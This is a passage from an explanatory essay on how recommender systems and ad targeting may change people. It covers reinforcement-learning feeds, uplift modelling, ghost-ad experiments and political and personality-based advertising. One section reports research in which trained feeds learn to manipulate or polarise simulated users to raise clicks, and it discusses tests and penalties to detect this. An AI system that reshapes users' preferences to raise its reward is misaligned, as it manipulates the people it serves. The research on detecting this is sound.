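When *b* is positive and smaller than 1 + *δ*, the forecast settles at *s* / (1 + *δ* − *b*). For example, if a good video has *s* = 60, a weaker one has *s* = 40, and *b* is 1.2, both forecasts grow forever without a penalty. With *δ* = 1, they settle at 75 and 50 seconds, so the better video ranks first despite the platform's strong influence.

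The ranking can be wrong if prominence helps some videos more than others. If *b* is 0.5 for the good video and 0.75 for the weaker one, the forecasts settle at 120 and 160 seconds without a penalty, so the weaker video ranks first. Hardt shows that engineers could detect such influence from three successive models. The football forecast rose by 0.8 points and then by 0.32, and dividing the second rise by the first gives an influence of 0.4. This works only if nothing else changes people's behaviour in the meantime.

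Hardt's result also requires the platform to keep showing every kind of item at least sometimes. A feed that always shows the leading topic doesn't meet this condition unless some of its choices are made at random. People's outside interests can also help. When a football viewer searches for a recipe because friends are coming to dinner, the search gives the platform evidence about cooking that its feed did not produce.

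Neither remedy is sure to work if exposure itself creates liking. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration usually slows the drift but can speed it up, because it helps the system discover which items users grow to like fastest through exposure. They conclude that a platform would need a steadily growing supply of new items, so that it never has to show the same one endlessly. Social feeds get new posts every second, but an "item" in this model can also be a whole category such as football, and new categories are much rarer.

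## Systems that plan several recommendations ahead

A model trained only to predict clicks is not rewarded for changing a person's tastes, even if the change brings more clicks next week. Reinforcement learning can reward such a change because it trains a system, through trial and error, to choose actions that increase a total reward over time. In a video feed, that total can include the user's responses to videos the system has not shown yet, so changing the user can raise it.

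### How a feed counts later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a feed in the standard terms of reinforcement learning:

- The state is what the system has on record about the user, such as clicks in each category over the last hour and the last day.
- The action is the item, or batch of items, that the system shows next.
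- The reward is a number that the system receives for the user's response, such as 1 for a click.
- The discount, *γ*, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the first item, *r*₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount therefore sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts reward. A short-sighted system has a discount of 0 and counts only the next response. With a discount of 0.8 per day, a purchase tomorrow counts 0.8, one in a week counts 0.21, and one in 15 days counts less than 0.04.

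Suppose a feed can start with item A or item B. Item A earns 1 now and doesn't change the user's taste, so the next step also earns 1. Item B earns 0.8 now but shifts the user's taste so that the next step earns 1.5. A system that considers only the current step picks A, while one that counts both steps equally picks B, because B's total is 2.3 and A's is 2. If the system multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor *γ*, the totals are 1 + *γ* for A and 0.8 + 1.5*γ* for B, so B has the higher total whenever *γ* is above 0.4.

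Designers don't have to tell the system that tastes can shift. A common method called Q-learning estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The estimate for B rises above 0.8 once the system has observed what tends to follow B.

The reward is the same however B produces the 1.5. Item B could be the first lesson of a guitar course, or a video that leaves the viewer angry enough to want another. It could also have revealed an existing taste without changing the viewer, which made the next recommendation better.

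### Why a changed user can be worth more

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a system could learn to choose items based on both a person's current interests and the items' long-term influence on that person. Predictable people are easier to satisfy, so the system can get more clicks by making people more predictable. For example, a user who clicks on half of all football videos and half of all cooking videos will click on 50 of every 100 videos, whatever mix the feed shows. If that user starts clicking on 90 percent of football videos and 10 percent of cooking videos, their average interest in the two topics is unchanged, but an all-football feed now gets 90 clicks per 100 videos.

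*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) adds two more reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste can bring more engagement than a mild one.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike study the more general problem of learning systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later receive. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that a recommender could raise its average score this way by attracting more users who are easy to recommend for, or by changing the tastes of the users it already has.

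Krueger and colleagues call the incentives hidden because a system may not act on them until its training procedure changes. They experimented with population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and repeatedly builds on the ones that score best. Even if no copy plans ahead, one that happens to influence users profitably is more likely to be kept. Companies do something similar when they test many versions of a feed and keep the one that brings people back.

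Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for whether a system acts on its incentive to change users. The test compares the system's policy with the one the same training would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what people want. If the two policies differ, the actual system is exploiting its influence. A feed that changes people by accident does not meet this standard, because it would have made the same choices in the imaginary world.

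### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether Q-learning would find such a strategy. The system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two. In the simulation, an article from the opposing side makes people keener on their own side, a rule based on research into social media users. The chance of a click can't rise above 75 percent.

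With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse, and the same pattern appeared with users the system had not been trained on. Centrists, whom the simulated rule did not affect, were mostly shown what they already preferred.

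A hypothetical example shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose the system has used seven recommendations to identify a strong left user and has 23 left. Showing only left-wing articles would get an average of 9.2 clicks. The system could instead start with seven right-wing articles, which would get an average of 0.7 clicks. If those are enough to push the user to the 75 percent limit, the remaining 16 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, for a total of 12.7.

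In the actual simulation, the advantage was much less clear. A crude alternative policy picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards, although it polarised users only by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful policy when a safer one was nearly as good. It also means a company could have given up the harmful policy with little loss of reward.

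The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find an indirect strategy for changing people when one exists, but the researchers wrote the rule about opposing articles, so it can't show that such a strategy exists for real users. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is proven to converge on the best policy. Large platforms need neural-network versions, which have no such guarantee and might miss the strategy.

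### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict how a new recommender would affect people before anyone deployed it. They used data platforms already have, the lists each user saw and the items the user chose, to train a model that estimates the user's current tastes. They trained it by checking its estimates against the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the model estimates the user's tastes, simulates a choice from the list the recommender would show, adds that choice to the history, and repeats.

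The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay in two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a system could score higher by shifting tastes there. After training on 7,500 ten-step histories, the model estimated tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's exact rules.

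The next problem was to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and measure how far a recommender departs from them, instead of defining bad changes directly. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change a user would go through with a random feed, which stands in for natural development. They score the items a user chooses by three sets of tastes: the user's current tastes, the tastes the user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed with the random feed. If a system turns a cooking fan into a politics fan and then shows politics, it scores well by the user's current tastes and badly by the other two.

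To penalise unwanted shifts, they train the system to maximise the sum of all three scores rather than the first alone. The table gives the results.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
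| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planning system got the most engagement, but its sum was 35 percent lower than the short-sighted system's. The short-sighted system's sum was 40 percent lower than that of the planning system with the penalty. These comparisons used the simulation's true rules for both training and scoring. When the researchers trained the planning systems on the learned user model instead, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52.

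The percentages are less impressive than they look, because the penalised system was trained on the same sum the researchers used to judge it and so ought to do better. It also got about 30 percent less engagement than the planning system, which would be a large loss for a company that sells advertising. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and they note that real settings may differ. A random feed is also a debatable stand-in for natural development, for the reasons given in the first section.

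Another proposal is to fix a model of the user's tastes in advance and reward the system for recommending what that model predicts the user would enjoy. The system then gains nothing by changing the real user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes. They suggest combining several models, in which the one that represents the user optimizes only for the short term, while others plan ahead for creators or for society.

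### What platforms have deployed

In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues described a reinforcement-learning system at YouTube. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), the system nominated a short list of videos from a catalogue of roughly a million. A separate model then ranked these videos together with those nominated by other systems.

The policy gives every video a probability. Training goes through logged recommendations and raises a video's probability according to the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. This is called a policy gradient method, because it adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of every action. YouTube had to learn from choices that older systems had made, so it multiplied each adjustment by

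(*π* / *β*) × *K*(1 − *π*)^(*K*−1)

Here *π* is the probability that the new policy recommends the video, *β* is the estimated probability that the older systems recommended it, and *K* is the number of videos to nominate. The first part reweights the log much as Bing's researchers did, so the new policy doesn't favour videos just because YouTube used to show them often. The second part helps the policy find a good set of videos rather than a single best one. With *K* set to 16, as at YouTube, this second part is almost 16 for a video with a probability of 0.1 percent but only 0.08 for one with a probability of 30 percent.

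In live tests, the first correction increased the number of videos people watched by 0.53 percent and nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, but it had no significant effect on watch time. Adding the second correction raised watch time by 0.85 percent. Neither result shows that planning helped because, as Rawat points out, the paper never tested different discount factors. The gains may have come entirely from a better choice of videos.

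Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send some notifications. Its platform, Horizon, can check beforehand whether the system's actions affect any recorded feature of the state that also predicts reward. If there is no such feature, engineers can use a simpler method that compares immediate results. Rawat presents this check as a way to choose an algorithm, but it is also a partial test for the incentive that worried Russell. If a feature that meets both conditions describes the user, such as how active the person has been lately, the system may be able to raise its reward by changing it.

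The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has gone further and made return visits the target. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to minimise the time between visits. For each request, the system sets the weights of eight predictions, such as viewing time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. Each return counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, so the 14th still counts about half as much as the first. A system like this can gain whether users return because they are more satisfied or because they have formed a habit.

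Another Kuaishou system plans around the relationship between a viewer and an author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats this relationship as a progression from clicking to following to sending paid gifts. The system adjusts an author's ranking according to the clicks, views, follows and gifts predicted over all the pair's future encounters. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, a related app, it raised total revenue by an estimated 38.64 percent, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 to 60 percent.

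Li and colleagues say they want to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between viewer and author. Their system succeeds if a casual viewer becomes a paying fan. The viewer's behaviour has then changed as the engineers intended, but perhaps only because the system found a performer the viewer would always have liked.

Meta has applied the idea to a recommender that runs on an auction. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) add an estimate of a user's future conversions to the usual score of bid times conversion rate. The estimate covers about the next 15 days and makes up at most 8 percent of the combined score. The paper is unusually direct that the system can gain from a change in the user, saying that a good policy works partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity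 to convert".

In a six-week test with about 40 million people in each group, conversions rose by 4 to 10 percent. This gain is far larger than those on the video platforms, but it may have little to do with planning. The estimate of future conversions includes the immediate one and ignores the size of the bid. Adding this estimate to the score therefore moves cheap items with high conversion rates up the ranking, which would raise conversions even if nobody's later behaviour changed.

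*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system deployed at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images. Pinterest's engineers avoided policy gradients because they are hard to train and deploy. Instead, they trained ordinary prediction models to estimate the saves, downloads, screenshots and other actions that a recommendation will lead to later in the session, giving earlier actions more weight. Another model predicts whether a person will open an image and abandon it within a second, and the system ranks such images lower. Pinterest now uses rewards of this kind in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

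Pinterest also tries to widen what people do on its app. In training, it counts engagement with images unlike anything in a user's established interests double. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose slightly, by 0.18 percent. The users may have acquired new interests, or their feeds may have started showing them images that matched interests they already had.

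The table compares the planning horizons and the gains in live tests.

| System | How far ahead it counts | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, nominated videos | 4 to 10 hours | Watch time +0.85% |
| Kuaishou, return visits | Many visits, with a discount of 0.95 | App opens +0.450%, daily users +0.2%, next-day retention +0.053% |
| Kuaishou, viewers and authors (short videos) | Later encounters with the same author | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
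| Meta, auction | About 15 days | Conversions +4% to +10% |
| Pinterest, later downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue that two other deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning without planning ahead, because they learn to agree with a model that scores items instead of optimising long-term reward. Their own music recommender, built at the Russian company VK, plans over a whole listening session. It beat ordinary next-song prediction on estimated session reward, but only in an offline test on recorded data.

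### Would a real system learn to change people?

The deployed systems have an incentive to change users to the extent that their rewards include later behaviour, but finding a way to change them is much harder than in a simulation. Suppose one kind of video raises the chance that a viewer returns tomorrow from 50 to 50.1 percent. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 4 million viewers in each group to detect this reliably. A large platform has enough viewers. But to learn separately which videos bring back each of a hundred kinds of people, it would need 400 million in each group, unless its model could apply what it learned about one kind to another.

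The records are also incomplete. Li and colleagues could match consecutive encounters between a viewer and an author in only 47 percent of cases, so they trained another model to estimate the missing next states. YouTube's correction covers the choice of a video but not the later choices that produced the rest of the reward, so its system scored a video partly by what older recommenders had shown afterwards. This makes it difficult to discover a planned sequence of several videos.

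Most of these systems have horizons too short to reward a slow change in taste. A system with a ten-hour horizon gains nothing from an interest that takes a month to develop, although it could still benefit from a viewer's mood or reluctance to stop watching. Kuaishou's retention system has a longer horizon, but it can only adjust eight weights. It could learn to favour videos that get comments, for example, but it cannot directly show someone a run of right-wing articles followed by left-wing ones.

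One comparison isolates the effect of planning further ahead. Cai and colleagues built a simulator from Kuaishou's data and trained a basic version of their system in it twice. When the system counted only the next return, simulated users came back after an average of 2.001 days. When it also counted later returns, with a discount of 0.9, the average fell to 1.961 days, a small improvement of about an hour.

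A small average gain doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people, and a ban on planning wouldn't prevent shifts in taste. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted system moved users in the same direction as the planning system, though not as far. Ordinary feedback loops can also narrow a feed without any incentive to do so. However, a short-sighted system has no incentive to choose items for the changes they cause in users, unless the company's tests create one.

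None of these deployments shows that a recommender has learned to change what people want. The companies measured viewing, visits and purchases, and better matching of recommendations to existing preferences could explain every gain. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the later papers from Kuaishou, Meta and Pinterest include no such measurement. The clearest evidence of a deployed system changing its users is still Google's work on ads blindness.

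A platform could use Google's method to compare a planning system with a short-sighted version that is otherwise identical. A lasting difference between the two systems' users would mean that planning had changed them. Engineers could test whether the planning system had learned to exploit that change by retraining it in a simulator where users' tastes stay fixed and checking whether it still made the same recommendations.

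## Advertising aimed at the people who can be moved

A feed that plans ahead can raise its score either by changing a person or by finding things the person already likes. An advertiser who pays only for the sales that an ad causes is paying only for changed behaviour. To spend that money well, the advertiser needs to know whose mind the ad will change, and these may not be the people most likely to buy. Lewis, Rao and Reiley describe this in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* as a shift of focus from "who to hit" to "what do I get".

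Uplift is the chance that a person acts after seeing the ad, minus the chance that the same person acts without it:

*τ* = P(acts | ad) − P(acts | no ad)

Suppose person X has a 30 percent chance of buying a pair of shoes after seeing an ad and a 29 percent chance without it. For person Y, the chances are 6 percent and 2 percent. A model that predicts purchases ranks X higher, while an uplift model ranks Y higher because the ad raises Y's chance of buying by 4 percentage points and X's by only 1.

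If the shop shows the ad to 1,000 people like X, it records 300 sales, but 290 of them would have happened anyway. With 1,000 people like Y, it records only 60 sales, but the ad caused 40 of them. Crediting the ad with every sale makes the first group look five times as good, although the ad caused four times as many sales in the second. The value of showing the ad to each person in the auction also depends on which sales the shop bids for. If it bids $20 for any sale, showing the ad to X is worth $6.00 and showing it to Y is worth $1.20. If it bids $20 only for a sale the ad causes, X is worth $0.20 and Y is worth $0.80.

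Uplift can also be negative. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a company that sent all its customers an offer meant to keep them, after which the share who left rose to 10 percent. The offer may have reminded some of them that they could leave. When the company used an uplift model to choose which 30 percent of customers got the offer, the share who left fell from 9 percent to 7.8 percent.

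By definition, a system that targets uplift gains from changing the user, which answers the first of the three questions from the first section. Uplift includes both welcome and harmful changes.

### Estimating a difference that nobody can observe

Advertisers can't observe what the same person would do both with and without seeing an ad, so they withhold the ad from some people at random and compare the two groups. If people like Y buy at 6 percent in the group that could see the ad and at 2 percent in the other, their estimated uplift is 4 percentage points.

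According to *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018), the simplest way to estimate uplift from such an experiment is to train two models. One predicts purchases among people who got the ad, the other among people who did not, and the estimated uplift is the first prediction minus the second. Because each model is trained to predict purchases rather than uplift, small errors in the two predictions can exceed the difference between them. If each prediction can be off by one point in either direction, the estimated uplift for X could be anywhere from −1 to 3.

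*Online-to-Offline Advertisements as Field Experiments* (2020), which predicts whose visits to a shop an ad will bring about, also describes a way to use a single model. It gives each person a new label, *Z*. The label is 1 if the person got the ad and came back, or did not get the ad and did not come back, and 0 otherwise. When a coin flip decides who gets the ad, the uplift is

*τ* = 2 × P(*Z* = 1) − 1

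For Y, the chance that *Z* is 1 is half of 6 percent plus half of 98 percent, or 52 percent, which gives an uplift of 4 points. For X, it is half of 30 percent plus half of 71 percent, or 50.5 percent, which gives an uplift of 1 point. An ordinary prediction model trained on *Z* therefore learns the uplift directly.

Engineers can't check these predictions person by person, so they check them in groups. They rank everyone by predicted uplift, take the top tenth, and compare those in that tenth who got the ad with those who didn't. Then they do the same for the top fifth, and so on. If the model is good, most of the extra sales come from people near the top of the ranking.

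All of this needs experiments, which cost money. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) points out that withholding ads at random means skipping some good prospects and paying to reach some poor ones. It proposes giving promising customers a higher chance of getting the ad, without making it certain for anyone, and then correcting for the unequal chances, much as Bing's researchers reweighted their pages. The advertising company Criteo has published data from large randomised campaigns so that others can build uplift models without paying for their own experiments. The estimates also depend on matching sales to people. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) examines when an advertiser can still be sure that an ad had any effect after privacy protections have made that matching less reliable.

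### Ghost ads

In most campaigns, many of the people who could see an ad never do, because they don't open the app that week or because another advertiser outbids the campaign. Their purchases contain no information about the ad's effect and add noise to the comparison with the control group. It would be better to compare the people who saw the ad with the people in the control group who would have seen it, but an ordinary log doesn't record who those people are.

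The older solution was to show the control group a different ad, usually for a charity, and count who saw it. The advertiser had to pay for the charity ads. The method also fails on platforms that choose an audience for each ad, because the people likely to click on a charity ad differ from those likely to click on a shoe ad.

*Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) proposed using a log entry instead. When someone in the control group opens a page, the system runs the auction as if the campaign could win. If the campaign does win, the system records a "ghost ad" and shows the runner-up. The advertiser can then compare people who saw the ad with people who have a ghost ad. If only a tenth of each group would see the ad, the experiment needs about a tenth as many people as it would to get the same precision from comparing the whole groups. On platforms where the system can't follow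 the auction to the end, a variant of the method records predicted showings for both groups.

An online retailer tried the predicted version on retargeting ads, which target people who have already visited a shop's site. Johnson and colleagues found that the ads raised visits by 17.2 percent and purchases by 10.5 percent, even though these people were the most likely to come back anyway. The test cost at most a tenth of what the older methods would have cost. Google has since described the same approach to advertisers in Think with Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness*.

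### What goes wrong without an experiment

Many advertisers skip the experiment and compare people who saw the ad with people who did not, adjusting for factors such as age and location. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested this method using 15 randomised campaigns that ran on Facebook in 2015.

One of them, for a retailer, involved 25.5 million users. Facebook put 70 percent in a test group and 30 percent in a control group. Whenever the retailer's ad won an auction for someone in the control group, that person got the second-place ad. In the test group, 0.045 percent of people bought something from the retailer online, against 0.033 percent in the control group, a lift of 38 percent. (To protect the advertisers, the researchers multiplied all purchase rates by an undisclosed number, so only the comparisons mean anything.)

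Only 37 percent of the test group saw an ad, so the group's whole gain of 0.012 percentage points over the control group must have come from them. Among those who saw the ad, the gain was therefore 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.033 points. They bought at a rate of 0.079 percent and would have bought at a rate of 0.046 percent without the ad, so the true lift among them was 73 percent. Someone without a control group could easily conclude that the ad had tripled sales, because only 0.025 percent of the rest of the test group bought.

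The people who saw the ad were therefore already almost twice as likely to buy as those who did not. Gordon and colleagues give three reasons: people who spend more time on Facebook also do more of other things online, Facebook's software shows ads to people it predicts will buy, and other advertisers' bids affect who is left to see the ad. Better targeting makes a simple comparison of the two groups more misleading, because a system that picks people who are already likely to buy will always have high sales among them.

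Statistical adjustment often failed to remove the difference. Gordon and colleagues had data on each user's age, friends, phone, neighbourhood and activity, plus a Facebook score summarising thousands of behaviours. In half of the campaigns, every method they tried still got the percentage lift wrong by a factor of three. The methods usually overstated the ad's effect, but sometimes understated it. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler (2022) also had rich data, and used newer methods, but still could not reliably estimate an ad's effect.

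eBay is the best-known case of a company that had been misled in this way. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested its search ads, using 210 regional media markets for part of the work. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked on them used the free link instead. Ads on other searches did win some business from people who were new to eBay or seldom used it. But most of the money went on regular customers, who would have bought anyway.

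Even with a proper experiment, an advertiser may not be able to tell whether an ad made money. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao explained in 2015 that this is because spending varies enormously from person to person, while the amount spent on advertising to each of them is tiny. Suppose a shop spends 20 cents per person on ads and keeps half of each sale as profit. The ads break even if they add 40 cents to the average person's purchases, and return 25 percent if they add 50 cents. If spending has a standard deviation of $50, then by the usual rule of thumb the shop needs 250,000 people in each group to detect the 40 cents, and 4 million in each to tell the two outcomes apart. Without random assignment, it has no realistic chance of telling them apart. If average spending is $10 and people who see the ad would have spent 1 percent more anyway, that adds 10 cents to the ad's apparent effect, as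 much as the difference between breaking even and a 25 percent return.

In good experiments, ads usually have a modest effect. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, averaging 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17 percent and conversions by 8 percent. Results vary a lot between campaigns. Among the Facebook trials that counted purchases, one showed a lift of 25 percent, while another showed a lift of 1 percent that could have been zero.

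### Meta makes the difference a target

In April 2025 Meta began to offer advertisers a setting called Incremental Attribution, according to Lee's *Incremental Attribution on Meta*. Attribution rules determine which sales an ad gets credit for. A common setting credits the ad with any purchase within seven days of a click or one day of a view, so X's purchase would count in full. The new setting tries to count only purchases that the ad caused. Berberi's *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026* explains that in early 2026 Meta changed what counts as a click under its standard rules and kept the incremental setting as an alternative.

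Briefly's *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking* notes that the attribution model an advertiser picks influences how ads are delivered as well as how results are reported. Haus' *Meta Is Changing Its Attribution Settings*, from a company that sells advertising measurement, makes the same point more cautiously. An advertiser who turns on incremental attribution is in effect asking Meta to look for people like Y.

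According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta uses a model trained on data from thousands of earlier campaigns instead of withholding ads from a control group in each of these campaigns. The model should work better than the adjustments that failed in the Facebook trials, provided that the earlier data include enough experiments and the new campaign resembles the old ones. A campaign for a new kind of product may not resemble them. Because Meta both sells the ads and estimates how many sales they caused, a careful advertiser would occasionally run an ordinary experiment as a check. Lee adds that Meta can count only the sales it can see, which excludes many on Amazon, on TikTok's shop and in physical stores.

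The effect on users depends on what makes someone persuadable. If uplift is highest among people who don't know the product, the setting will show users more ads for unfamiliar things they might want and fewer for shoes they have already decided to buy. If uplift is highest among people who are tired, lonely or impulsive, the setting will direct more ads at them. Nobody outside Meta has the data to say which group is larger.

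### Ads in election campaigns

Uplift is useful to political campaigns because persuasive ads are wasted on loyal supporters and firm opponents. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, an early user, contacted randomly chosen voters, surveyed people afterwards, and modelled which kinds of voter had shifted their views.

Many campaigns use a cruder method. Before the 2020 US election, Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed them at people with a modelled Trump-support score between 30 and 70 out of 100, a middling chance of voting, and little interest in politics or little education. But a score of 50 reflects only uncertainty about whom a voter supports, not whether an ad can change the voter's mind.

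Acronym withheld its ads from a random group of 288,000 people. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) measured the ads' effect by comparing this group's voting records with those of 1.7 million people in the target group. People whom Facebook could match to an account saw an average of 754 ads each, far more than in most earlier experiments.

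Average turnout hardly changed, with an estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points and a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance, but the 0.7-point gap between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). Facebook could match only about 60 percent of the target group, so the effect on people who saw the ads was probably somewhat larger. The study could not measure how anyone voted, so it may have missed changes of mind among people who would have voted anyway.

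Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person it was trying to reach. If it spent evenly across those people, each extra vote from a Biden leaner cost around $670. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that changing turnout with digital ads is expensive, and that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide that election.

A second experiment removed political ads for some Facebook and Instagram users in the last six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users with Meta's cooperation. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, knowledge, opinions of the candidates, polarisation or trust in the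 election. The researchers could rule out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations, or about two years of its long-run growth in the United States.

One reason may be that few of the ads were meant to change minds. Allcott and colleagues found that 46 percent of the presidential ads were for raising donations and only 26 percent were for persuasion. Most of the ads went to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The result also applies only to the end of a bitter campaign in which most people had already decided. Ads could have a larger effect earlier in the year, or in a local race where voters barely know the candidates.

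Even ads that people engage with may not change what they do. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of ads that encouraged people from under-registered groups to register. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement, but there was no sign that they increased registrations.

### Matching the ad to the personality

The best-known claim that online ads can do much more comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British company that worked on Trump's 2016 campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts its chief executive's boast that the company swayed voters by inferring their personalities from online data and playing on their psychological weaknesses. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. Its boasts were sales talk and are poor evidence that the method worked.

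Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They used a database linking people's Facebook Likes to their answers on a personality questionnaire. Liking "Stargate", for instance, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Because Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, the researchers could reach introverts and extraverts without giving them a questionnaire.

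In the first experiment, the researchers advertised a beauty retailer to women in Britain, using one set of ads written for extraverts and another for introverts. They showed both sets to each group. The table gives the results.

| Ads written for | Audience | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |
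| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |

People who got the matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but no more likely to click. Matching the ads added about one purchase for every 19,000 people reached. In the second experiment, for a crossword app, matching ads to how open people were to new experiences raised installations by about 30 percent. The increase came almost entirely from people who preferred the familiar. The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. An ad that offered the game as a way to relax after a hard day got about 15 percent more installations than the company's usual ad, which promised intense action.

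Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the people who saw the matching ads were not comparable to those who saw the others. The researchers chose the audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected which members of that audience saw it, favoring people likely to respond. Different ads can therefore reach different mixes of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2021) call divergent delivery. Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, and keen shoppers buy at twice the rate of everyone else. If the software shows the first ad to a group that is 80 percent keen shoppers and the second to a group of the same size that is 20 percent keen shoppers, the first will appear to sell 50 percent more.

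In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues accept that delivery software can distort such studies but think it unlikely to explain their results. The table gives them some support. If the software had found better customers for one set of ads, that set would have done better with both audiences, whereas each set did better with the audience it was written for. But the software could still have produced this pattern if it learned separately, within each audience, who responds to which ad. To settle the point, an experiment would have to fix in advance who sees which ad.

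The same problem affects the tests that platforms sell to advertisers. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns that when a platform compares two ads, the result mixes the effect of the ads with the effect of their audiences. An advertiser can still use the result to choose the ad that will do better on that platform with those settings, but a psychologist can't use it to determine which message is more persuasive.

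The 2017 study has another gap, which matters more for uplift. Its first two experiments compared matching ads with mismatched ones, and the third compared a tailored ad with a standard one, but none had a group that saw no ad. The study therefore can't show how many of the 390 women who bought from the beauty retailer would have bought without seeing an ad.

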